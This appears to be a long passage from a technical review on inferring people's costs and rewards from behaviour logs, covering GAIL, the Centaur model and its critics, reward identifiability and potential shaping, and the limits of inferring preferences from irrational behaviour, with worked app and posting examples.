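Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, deals with cascading errors by comparing long-run patterns of behaviour. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed it in 2016. The pattern it matches is the occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of situation and action turns up over time, with later periods discounted. Rawat and Rust state the problem as

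min over π, max over D of E_person[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − κH(π)

D is the discriminator, which gives each combination a score between 0 and 1, and π is the policy, which is trained to produce behaviour that D can't distinguish from the person's. H is the policy's entropy, weighted by κ. For any given policy, the best score for a combination is its frequency in the person's record divided by the sum of its frequencies in the person's and the policy's records. If posting on a quiet evening makes up 30% of the person's record and 10% of the policy's, the score is 0.75, and the policy learns to do it more often. Once the frequencies match, every score is 0.5 and the scores stop changing the policy.

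A copy that drifts into unfamiliar situations gets low scores there, so it learns to avoid them. But it has to act during training, so an analyst with only an old log needs a simulator, as with guided cost learning.

GAIL never estimates a cost function. Rawat and Rust warn against treating the discriminator's score as one, because the score depends on how often a situation comes up, and that depends on the transition law. They cite an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, whereas an ant trained on the reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning developed a new crawling gait. The result isn't evidence about people, but it shows that a policy learned without a cost function can fail when the body changes.

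### Centaur and its successors

The best-known recent generative model of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into plain English, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript follows one participant through a session, recording the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. Training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's own, and penalised only errors in predicting the participant's responses. Centaur is therefore behaviour cloning on a very large scale, where the situation is the transcript so far.

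Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 64%, 57% and 56% for the participant's actual response. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were available.

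The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. As Namazova and colleagues point out, researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, but here each cognitive model used the same parameters for everyone. Centaur, however, could infer a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. On a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, it scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model, where lower is better. On a task with three options, when the most similar training experiments had two, it scored 0.42 against 0.98. Centaur made each prediction after seeing what the participant had done so far in the new task, so these results, though impressive, are not forecasts made in advance. A platform that wants to know what will happen if it hides replies has no choices made under that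 change to look at.

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns what it uses to make its predictions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when it was given no task. With the choice history removed, it did worse than specialised models on other tasks. If they are right, Centaur works partly like a Hawkes process, predicting later choices from earlier ones whatever the person is trying to achieve.

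In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. On the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, it still beat the specialised models, although it did worse than with the real instructions. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The order to press J is a poor test of this, because Centaur's task is to predict the participant. A participant who has already pressed other keys dozens of times is not following the order, so a sensible human reader of the transcript would ignore it too.

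Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a finer test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then kept the layout of the transcripts but replaced what participants saw and the outcomes they received with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their performance below chance. Choice history alone therefore can't account for their accuracy. The drop below chance suggests that the unusual transcripts also disrupted the models' predictions, so the 75.7% probably overstates how much they rely on the content.

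Their other results are less favourable to the whole approach. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices in 160 experiments beat the best model without such training. The comparison was hard because most of the fourteen were much smaller than that model, but their training still gave most of them little advantage in new experiments.

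Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur behaves like a participant when it runs on its own choices. When Namazova and colleagues tested this on the task with the swap, Centaur never switched to the better option in some runs. Llama switched more convincingly, although its predictions were worse. They compared the models with a simulated learner rather than people on this task, but few people are likely to stay with the losing option for fifty trials. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn, and Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur did not. In earlier simulations of the same task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The later result is hard to reconcile with their finding on exploration, though not with the one on earnings.

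*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, 25 per experiment, and some of the theories carried over to ten experiments with real people. Participants in these experiments chose between two options, so the experiments were an easier test than learning tasks, where one choice affects what the participant learns next.

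What counts as a good prediction also depends on the purpose. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested twenty language models in *BehaviorBench*, using economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models came closer to the average response but understated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that variety but were often worse at predicting a particular person. Estimating how many people will leave a platform requires the whole distribution, while a recommendation has to suit one user.

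Other critics think that Centaur would explain little even if its predictions were perfect. According to Science (2025), they pointed out that it can recall far more digits than a person can and react faster than any human could. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such failures to the model's lack of even the most basic limits on human thinking. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur reads a story about somebody taking part in an experiment and predicts how it continues, rather than taking part itself. That description is fair, but it would apply equally to a human expert who read the transcripts and made forecasts. It is a much stronger objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind than as a forecaster.

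### A cost function that is only a prediction

It is tempting to conclude that inverse optimal control provides the explanation that Centaur lacks. But a cost function can be just as empty. One example is the log-policy cost, the one that behaviour cloning already provides, which makes any observed behaviour exactly optimal in the soft model. Rawat and Rust call the matching reward the trivial estimator. With γ = 1, the cost equals

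−log π(a|s) = c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

where c is the person's real cost function and V is the value function that goes with it. The formula takes everything the person expects to follow from an action and counts it as part of the cost of the action itself.

In the posting example, a quiet evening costs 2, writing costs 1, and β is 0.9. The person dislikes writing and does it only for the replies, posting on 69% of evenings. The log-policy cost is 0.37 for posting and 1.17 for not posting, whether the evening is quiet or lively. An analyst who took these as the person's actual costs would wrongly conclude that the person enjoys posting, or at least minds it less than doing nothing, and doesn't care about replies.

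Now the platform hides all replies, so every evening is quiet. Under the real costs, posting brings no benefit, and the person posts on 27% of evenings. Under the log-policy cost, they still post on 69% of evenings, as behaviour cloning also predicts.

The two cost functions differ even more in the welfare effects they imply. Under the real costs, the change raises the person's expected total cost from about 8.3 to 16.9, starting from a quiet evening and including the value of the private shocks. Under the log-policy cost, this total is zero in every situation, both before and after the change, so the platform's analyst would report that nobody was worse off.

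Both cost functions fit the original log perfectly, so a perfect fit does not prove that a cost function is the true one, however much data the analyst has. The log-policy reward is only one of many rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

The contrast between fitting behaviour and inferring costs is less sharp than Wang and colleagues suggest. Inverse optimal control uses a cost function to give every trajectory a probability, and it can produce new trajectories, so it is a generative model in the statistical sense. Wang and colleagues train their inverse optimal control model as a generative adversarial network, a standard kind of generative model.

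Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) make this overlap explicit in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. In their framework, a planner turns parameters into behaviour, and the inverse problem is to find the parameters whose behaviour comes closest to what the person did. In behaviour cloning, the parameters describe a decision rule directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, they describe a utility that the planner maximises. Jarrett and colleagues complain that most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the utility only to mimic the person, when it could be used to understand how the person falls short of the ideal.

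### When the rules change

Economists would call the 69% a reduced-form result and the costs of 2 and 1 structural. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic argument for structural models in 1976. People choose their behaviour with the current policy in mind, he argued, so when a government changes the policy they will choose again, and relationships fitted to the old data may no longer hold. To forecast the new behaviour, we need to know what people want and how they expect the world to respond, then work out their best choice under the new rules.

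Lucas's argument shows why a forecast needs the right cost function, but it doesn't help an analyst find that function. The posting example follows his argument exactly only because we made up the costs and therefore know them, whereas an analyst has only the log. If the person is indifferent to replies and simply enjoys writing, at a cost of −0.8, the log looks the same but the structural forecast stays at 69%. The analyst reaches 27% only by assuming in advance that writing has a cost of 1.

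A reduced-form model can also predict the effect of a change that has happened before. If the platform hid replies for a few weeks last year, counting posts in those weeks may give a better forecast than a structural model would. The structural model's extra assumptions are worth making when the change is new.

| Approach | What the analyst estimates | What the analyst assumes | Usual test | Forecast after the rules change |
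|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkes process | Background rate and jumps | The shape of the jumps | Times of later events | Old jumps applied to new events |
| Behaviour cloning, including Centaur | Policy | New situations resemble logged ones | Next action | Old policy |
| GAIL | Policy | The copy can act in a real or simulated environment | Long-run frequencies | Old policy |
| Inverse optimal control | Cost function | Behavioural model, beliefs, discount factor, normalisation | Same as for the others | New best policy under the old costs |

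Analysts use inverse optimal control to predict behaviour after a change (the last column of the table), but they usually test it on data from before any change. On such data, a good policy with no cost function can do just as well.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reach a similar view about travel in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A model that reproduces the routes drivers take today may not predict what they will do when a road closes or a toll goes up. Even knowing drivers' true preferences is not enough if many of them change route at once, because the new traffic changes everyone's journey time. Similarly, if hiding replies on the social network makes a person's friends post less, that person has less to read and respond to, which a forecast for one user in isolation will miss.

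### Whether to infer mental states

The choice between the approaches matters most for welfare. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that many algorithms predict something other than what their designers want to know. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to find out what people like. Since people often click without thinking, a system can predict clicks very well and still serve its users badly. More data on clicks will not fix this. In their view, designers need to infer the mental state behind the behaviour, using what psychologists know about how the two differ.

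Kleinberg and colleagues give a strong argument for inferring something beyond behaviour, but a weaker one for inverse optimal control as people usually practise it. If someone scrolls mindlessly for an hour every night and regrets it, a method that treats behaviour as nearly optimal will assign scrolling a low cost. Their argument requires a model in which people can act against their own interests, and such a model needs still more assumptions about the person.

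Someone who prefers flexible predictors can object that inferring costs already takes too many assumptions. A predictor relies on future behaviour resembling past behaviour, which the analyst can check on held-out data. Inferring costs requires several further assumptions, and the analyst often can't tell from the log which of them are wrong. Rawat and Rust concede that a mistaken anchor action leaves the fit perfect but makes both the rewards and the forecasts wrong.

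Flexible predictors have also found patterns that theories miss. Oh and Gobet describe a neural network that Peterson and colleagues trained on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. It captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Binz and colleagues used Centaur similarly to study how people choose between two products rated by four experts. A reasoning model had generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, against 72.5 for Centaur. When Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not, they found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7 and was still simple enough to understand.

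Inverse optimal control could use predictors in the same way. If a flexible predictor predicts the same behavioural data much better than a cost function does, then the cost function, or the behavioural model around it, is missing something about the person. A tie would be much less informative, because the log-policy cost matches the best predictor by construction.

A model that only predicts behaviour seems to be enough for forecasts under unchanged conditions, since we can guess whether a person will post tomorrow without knowing why they post. It is not enough once a platform acts on the predictions, because the platform then behaves as if it had a cost function, even if it never wrote one down. For example, a platform that ranks its feed by predicted clicks is treating clicks as a measure of what users want, which is a cruder assumption about preferences than most economists would accept.

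## What theorems say perfect data can reveal

Suppose an analyst has unlimited data on a person's behaviour, and so knows the exact probability of every action in every situation and the exact transition law. The analyst also knows the discount factor and the temperature, and the person chooses by the softmax rule. More than one cost function would still fit the data. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would leave only one candidate, and several theorems describe exactly which candidates remain. Most of this work uses rewards instead of costs.

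### Two readings of one log

In a simple example, a person is either away from an app or inside it. When away, they can stay away, for a reward of 0, or open the app, for a reward of −1 because it interrupts something else. When inside, they can linger, for a reward of 2, or close the app, for a reward of 0. If they open the app or linger, they start the next period inside; otherwise they start it away. With β at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, they open the app in 82% of periods that start away and linger in 99% of periods that start inside.

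Now choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, called its potential, and change the rewards to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)]

where E is the average over the situations that can come next. Let Φ be −10 inside the app and 0 away from it. Staying away still pays 0. Opening now pays −1 + 9 = 8, lingering pays 2 − 10 + 9 = 1, and closing pays −10. The person behaves exactly as before.

The original rewards describe someone who enjoys the app (the enjoyment reading). The new ones describe someone who gets a rush from opening it and little from staying, but finds it painful to leave (the withdrawal reading). Under the enjoyment reading, the person's expected total reward, V, is 20.1 when they start inside the app and 17.3 when they start away from it. Under the withdrawal reading, V is 10.1 inside and still 17.3 away. The two readings fit the log equally well but imply opposite answers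 about whether the person is better off inside the app.

Kang gives a short proof that the behaviour cannot change. Let Q(s,a) be the value of an action under the original rewards, including everything that follows from it, and guess that the new value is Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every option in a situation raises V(s) by that number. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for the new rewards is then

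r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)] + β·E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

so the guess solves the equation, which has only one solution. The softmax rule depends only on differences between options in the same situation, where Φ(s) cancels. Put another way, each period subtracts the discounted potential of the next situation, and the next period adds it back. Over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting situation is left, and the person can't change that. Ng, Harada and Russell described this change to the rewards in 1999, and it is known as potential shaping.

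### The converse

Potential shaping is also the only ambiguity left in the soft model. With γ for the temperature, the softmax rule gives γ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where π is the policy. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = γ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β·E[V(s′)]

If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the logarithms. The rewards therefore differ by potential shaping, where Φ is the difference between their value functions. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for the economists' model.

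Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the machine-learning model and showed that V can be any function. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. For example, setting V to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward. The policy alone therefore provides no information about V, which an analyst needs to compare how well off someone is in different situations.

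Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. The app example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers are free. One is harmless, because a potential of 10 in both situations adds 1 to every reward. The other is how much better or worse it is to be inside the app than away from it, which separates enjoyment from withdrawal.

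For a person who always takes the best action, the ambiguity is much larger. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for everything would then explain any behaviour, since every action would be optimal. A strict optimiser's choices show only which option is best. Under the soft model, a rate of 82% also shows how strongly the person prefers opening, provided the softmax rule is right.

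The theorems also assume the temperature is known, because choices reveal only the ratio of rewards to temperature. Forecasting a person's choices doesn't require knowing the two separately, as long as the choices stay equally random, but comparing people does. Someone with twice the rewards and twice the temperature behaves just like the person in the example, so we can't tell from the logs which of them enjoys the app more.

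### When the app changes

Suppose the developer changes the app so that every visit ends after one period, whatever the person does. Lingering and closing now lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards matter. The reward for lingering is 2 higher than for closing under the enjoyment reading and 11 higher under the withdrawal reading. The probability of lingering is therefore 0.88 under the first reading and 0.99998 under the second.

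| Action | Enjoyment reward | Withdrawal reward | Frequency in the original app | Forecast after the change, enjoyment | Forecast after the change, withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 18% | 45% | 1% |
| Open | −1 | 8 | 82% | 55% | 99% |
| Linger | 2 | 1 | 99% | 88% | 99.998% |
| Close | 0 | −10 | 1% | 12% | 0.002% |

The developer would probably care most about the second row. Under the enjoyment reading, the change drives many users away, but under the withdrawal reading, users open the app at almost every opportunity. No amount of data from the original app would help the developer choose between these forecasts.

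The forecasts differ because the withdrawal reading attaches the pain to the act of closing the app. If it instead hurts to end up outside, however that happens, a forced ending after lingering hurts as much as closing the app, and the forecast returns to 88%. In general, if the reward can depend on the next situation, adding Φ(s) − βΦ(s′) leaves behaviour the same under every transition law. Cao and colleagues note that allowing this dependence makes no difference in a single fixed environment. It does make a difference once the environment changes, because if the reward can depend on the next situation, no redesign of how the app responds could separate enjoyment from pain at being outside, even though the two imply opposite things about the person's welfare.

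### Fixing one reward by assumption

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action. Write a₀ for the anchor and g(s) for the reward they assume it has in situation s. The equation for r above, applied to the anchor, becomes

V(s) = g(s) − γ log π(a₀|s) + β·E[V(s′)]

where the average is over what follows the anchor action. Everything on the right is known except V. As with the Bellman equation, repeated guesses converge on exactly one solution. Putting that V back into the equation for r gives the reward of every other action.

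Suppose the analyst assumes that staying away from the app and closing it both have a reward of 0. Staying away has a probability of 0.18, so V away from the app satisfies V = 1.73 + 0.9V, which gives V = 17.3. Closing has a probability of about 0.01, so V inside is 4.54 + 0.9 × 17.3, or 20.1. The reward for opening is then −0.2 + 17.3 − 0.9 × 20.1 = −1, and the reward for lingering is 2, so the analyst recovers the enjoyment reading.

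Another analyst assumes that the reward for closing is −10. The same calculation then gives V inside as 10.1 and rewards of 8 for opening and 1 for lingering, which is the withdrawal reading. Both analysts' rewards reproduce the log perfectly. Any other choice of anchor reward g would do the same, because the equation always has a solution and the resulting reward always produces the observed policy. Every choice of g therefore has the same likelihood, and data from one environment can't show that any of them is wrong.

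Kang is right that the anchor is a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. But Rawat and Rust are also right to call it "far from innocuous", because it can distort the forecasts people usually want the reward for. An error in the anchor's reward does no harm if it is the same in every situation. If staying away and closing the app both have a true reward of 3, setting both to zero lowers every reward by 3 and changes no forecast. The harm comes from treating the anchor as equally rewarding in situations where it isn't, such as when leaving an app is harder than never having opened it.

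An anchor is easier to defend when outside evidence supports it. In Rust's bus-engine problem, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust describe an alternative from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who assume that some known policy has an average reward of zero in every situation. This assumption is more flexible, but we can't check it from one log either.

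### Limiting what the reward can depend on

The analyst could instead assume that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. In the app, the person always chooses whether to be inside or away next period. If the actions themselves carried no reward, the only reason to prefer one would be the discounted difference in V, which is the same wherever the person starts. The log-odds of ending up inside would then be equal in both situations. They are 1.53 when the person is away and 4.53 when inside, so no state-only reward fits the data.

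When a state-only reward does exist, Cao and colleagues give a condition for it to be unique up to a constant. Two situations are linked if both can follow from the same situation. If each action has only one possible outcome, the condition is that chains of links connect all the situations. If mornings always lead to evenings and evenings to mornings, no chain connects the two, and an analyst could add 1 to the reward of every morning and subtract 1/β from every evening without affecting any choice. When outcomes are uncertain, the condition also requires enough variety in what the actions lead to.

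Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption to separate the reward from the potential. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only if the reward is state-only, outcomes are certain, the situations are linked, and training has reached an exact equilibrium. Cao and colleagues add that the original paper was imprecise about what it required of the available actions, and that its condition was too weak on some interpretations. The state-only assumption is usually the hardest to accept for human behaviour, because it rules out the effort of opening an app, the cost of making a purchase and the pain of quitting, which are often what the analyst wants to measure.

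A milder restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) tested this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest. Without the restriction, even observing the firm in two environments did not identify its reward. With the right three features, they recovered the reward exactly, including the constant. The restriction makes the reward unique by ruling out every reward the features can't express, so the result is only as trustworthy as the choice of features.

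### Watching behaviour under different conditions

Changing the environment adds evidence rather than another assumption about rewards. Suppose the enjoyment reading is correct and the analyst has one log from the original app and one from the version where visits end after one period. The analyst can then work out the rewards as follows.

1. In the changed app, the person lingers in 88% of periods inside. The log-odds are 2, so lingering pays 2 more than closing.
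2. In the original app, the log-odds of lingering are 4.53. The extra 2.53 is the discounted advantage of being inside next period, so V is 2.53/0.9 = 2.81 higher inside than away.
3. The log-odds of opening are 1.53 in the original app. Subtracting the same 2.53 shows that opening pays 1 less than staying away.
4. The anchor equation, applied to closing and to staying away, gives a difference in V of 2.81 plus any difference between their rewards. Since V differs by 2.81, closing and staying away pay the same.

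The analyst has recovered all four rewards, up to a constant, without an anchor. The analyst did not use how often the person opens the changed app, so comparing that frequency with the forecast of 55% provides a check.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that the reward is unique up to a constant if the only potentials with the same effect in both environments are constant. Rolland and colleagues turn this into an easier test to apply. They stack the equations for both environments into a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. With n situations there are 2n unknown values, and the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

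The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the situation and the action, and to be the same in both environments. Someone who resents being thrown out of the app may have a new reward, and the analyst would mistake the resentment for part of the old one. The person must also have adjusted to the new environment, but in the first days after a change, people may still act on the old transition law.

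A change in the discount factor can also distinguish the two readings. A person with the same rewards who cared only about the current period would open the app 27% of the time under the enjoyment reading and more than 99.9% of the time under the withdrawal reading. In a simulation with ten situations and five actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted rewards to a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the search recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

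Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough only if the actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes. Finding the data is the larger obstacle, because nobody observes a discount factor directly and people who differ in patience probably also differ in their tastes.

A known deadline may be more practical. If the app is about to shut down, choices in the last period depend only on immediate rewards and on whatever follows the shutdown. Building on work by Kim and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires the analyst to know the value of what comes after the shutdown, and the person's rewards to stay the same as the deadline approaches.

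The two logs can also come from different people who share a reward. Suppose one user has the original app and another has the changed version, and only the second dislikes closing, which has a reward of −1 for that user. The second user's log-odds of lingering are then 3 instead of 2. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the two share a reward would conclude that both open the app without effort and that closing has a reward of −1.1 for both. Here the analyst could detect the error from the unused evidence, because the inferred rewards predict that the second user opens the changed app about two thirds of the time, while the true figure is 54%. With fewer actions or more unknowns, there might be no unused evidence to check.

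Sometimes a person's rewards can't be fully identified from behaviour, no matter how many environments or people are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem that includes an exogenous variable, which is one the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If rain adds 5 to the reward of every option, the person's choices stay the same, because they can't make it rain. Predictions of what the person will do are unaffected as long as the weather remains outside their control, but no one can tell from behaviour alone whether they are happier when it rains.

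### Forecasts that don't need the exact reward

An analyst who only wants a forecast may not need to resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) found that forecasts of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions used to identify the reward, but that important classes of counterfactual predictions are not.

Adding a known amount to a reward is a simple case. Suppose the developer charges a fee worth 1 unit of reward each time the person opens the app, and everything else stays the same. The reward for opening is now −2 under the enjoyment reading and 7 under the withdrawal reading. These rewards still differ by the same potential shaping, so the forecast under both readings is that opening falls from 82% to 80%. The harm to a person who starts away from the app is also the same, a drop in V of about 1.03, because the potential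 cancels when we subtract the new V from the old. The analyst still needs prices or some other source to convert the fee into units of reward.

The same argument applies to removing an option while leaving the others unchanged. It doesn't apply to proportional changes, because doubling the reward for lingering adds 2 under the enjoyment reading but only 1 under the withdrawal reading. It also doesn't generally apply to changes in the transition law, as the forced ending showed.

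For those changes, Rolland and colleagues give an exact test. Suppose an analyst has observed behaviour in two environments. All the rewards that fit both imply the same behaviour in a third if and only if observing the third would not narrow down the reward further. The test needs only the transition laws and discount factors, so the analyst can run it before anyone has acted in the new environment.

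Their simulated firm passed this test. Each of its 400 possible situations included a productivity level that changed by itself. Identifying a unique reward would have required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. Even so, the rewards that fitted behaviour in two environments with small productivity shocks all correctly predicted behaviour in one with much larger shocks. In a simulated grid where the wind pushed a walker around, behaviour under four wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under others, although the reward remained ambiguous. In both cases the missing information concerned something the decision-maker couldn't influence.

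### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

All of these results assume that the analyst knows what the person expects to happen in the new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops that assumption. It studies AI agents whose rewards the observer can see, so the unknown is the agent's model of cause and effect. It assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its own actions in the familiar environment and chooses the best action according to its model.

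In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease related to blood pressure. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The system has seen patients with that blood pressure, but hidden traits such as fitness may have affected both their blood pressure and their recovery. Two causal models can therefore fit everything the system has seen and still imply different best treatments for the new patients.

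Bellot and colleagues calculate how far apart such models can be. On a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1, the advantage that the system sees in one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If the system's real goal matches the visible reward only imperfectly, with at least 90% agreement on good outcomes, the bounds widen to −0.64 and 0.82. Observing behaviour in more environments narrows such ranges. But they prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the system learns only that something about the environment has changed, not how.

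These bounds cover every causal model that fits the observations, including some that a sensible agent would never adopt. Knowing more about how the world works narrows the bounds, and Bellot and colleagues show how to use some of that knowledge. The mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being a machine. If the developer announces that visits will be shorter, a user's response depends on what the user thinks will happen when a visit ends, so an analyst who knows the user's true reward function could still get the forecast wrong.

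### How much data it takes

Recent finite-sample results mostly concern how quickly an estimate approaches its target. The error of Kang and colleagues' GLADIUS algorithm shrinks as the log grows and, according to Rawat and Rust, as training continues. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) correct their reward estimates to make them less sensitive to errors in the values they learn from the log. They conjecture that their method is as precise as possible when the transition law is unknown. For the related task of estimating a given policy's values, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) guarantee convergence under weaker conditions, but only to an approximation that may differ from the true values.

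None of these guarantees removes the ambiguity. With more data, GLADIUS converges to the reward that its anchor picks out. If the anchor is wrong, more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

With several environments, the amount of data needed depends on how much the environments differ. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition laws can change the rank of the matrix, making a reward look identifiable when it isn't. They therefore require the matrix to pass the rank test by a margin that grows with the estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), cited by Rawat and Rust, found that passing the rank test is not enough when data are limited. The error in the reward also depends on the angles between the environments' transition laws, a measure of how different they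 are.

This effect can be large in the app example. When every visit ends after one period, 50 periods inside the app are enough to separate the two readings. The chance that the person never chooses to close the app in those 50 periods is about 0.2% under the enjoyment reading, while under the withdrawal reading they almost certainly never will. If lingering instead leads to a forced exit only 1% of the time, the person closes the app in 1.1% of periods inside under one reading and 0.9% under the other, and the analyst needs roughly ten thousand periods to tell them apart. If the app doesn't change at all, the analyst can't separate the two readings even with an endless log.

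## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

An analyst who knows how a person turns rewards into actions can narrow the possible rewards to a definite set. Nobody knows this about real people, who forget things, misjudge the odds, put off work and give in to temptation. The softmax rule treats all of this as random deviation from a sensible plan. When the deviations follow a pattern, an analyst who relies on the rule can wrongly infer that the person wanted something they did by mistake.

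### Goals and mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open. Asking the person would not help, because the table already contains their answers and the analyst would still have to decide which to believe.

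Christiano points out that even a perfect model of behaviour only lets a machine copy the person exactly, mistakes included. Helping the person do better requires knowing which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", but most such models just add noise to a rational plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour rules out no reward function unless the analyst assumes something about how the person plans. They describe a person by a reward function r and a planner h, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair of r and h is acceptable if h(r) = π, where π is the person's policy. Even if the analyst knows π exactly, every reward function belongs to some acceptable pair,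 because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

Take a person who looks after their health in most ways but smokes every evening. All of these pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but weak against cravings | Health is good | Someone who fails to quit |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | A flawless chooser who wants every cigarette |
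| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Someone who wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Someone who hates everything they do |
| Works against the reward, except during cravings | Health is bad | Someone who wants to be ill and mostly fails |

Observing a person in new environments can often distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It can't distinguish the person who fails to quit from the person who wants to be ill, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the actions the same in every environment.

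The theorem also affects anyone who acts on an inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. A helper who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule that reward function out.

### Whether simplicity helps

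Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help when the simplicity of a pair is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits can produce π with hardly any extra code, by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
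2. Given a program for π, a few more lines produce the flawless chooser, the person who wants nothing or the person who hates everything.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing a sensible pair also takes only a few lines, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

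The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is fair but informal. They prove that the absurd pairs are near the minimum length, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is not. If the brain contains something like separate goals and a planner, the shortest program for π might use them, and then the sensible pair would be near the minimum too.

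That would only produce a tie, though, which would not pick out the sensible pair. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a small difference in length could break the tie. But there is no reason to expect the difference to favour the sensible pair, because "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally short instructions.

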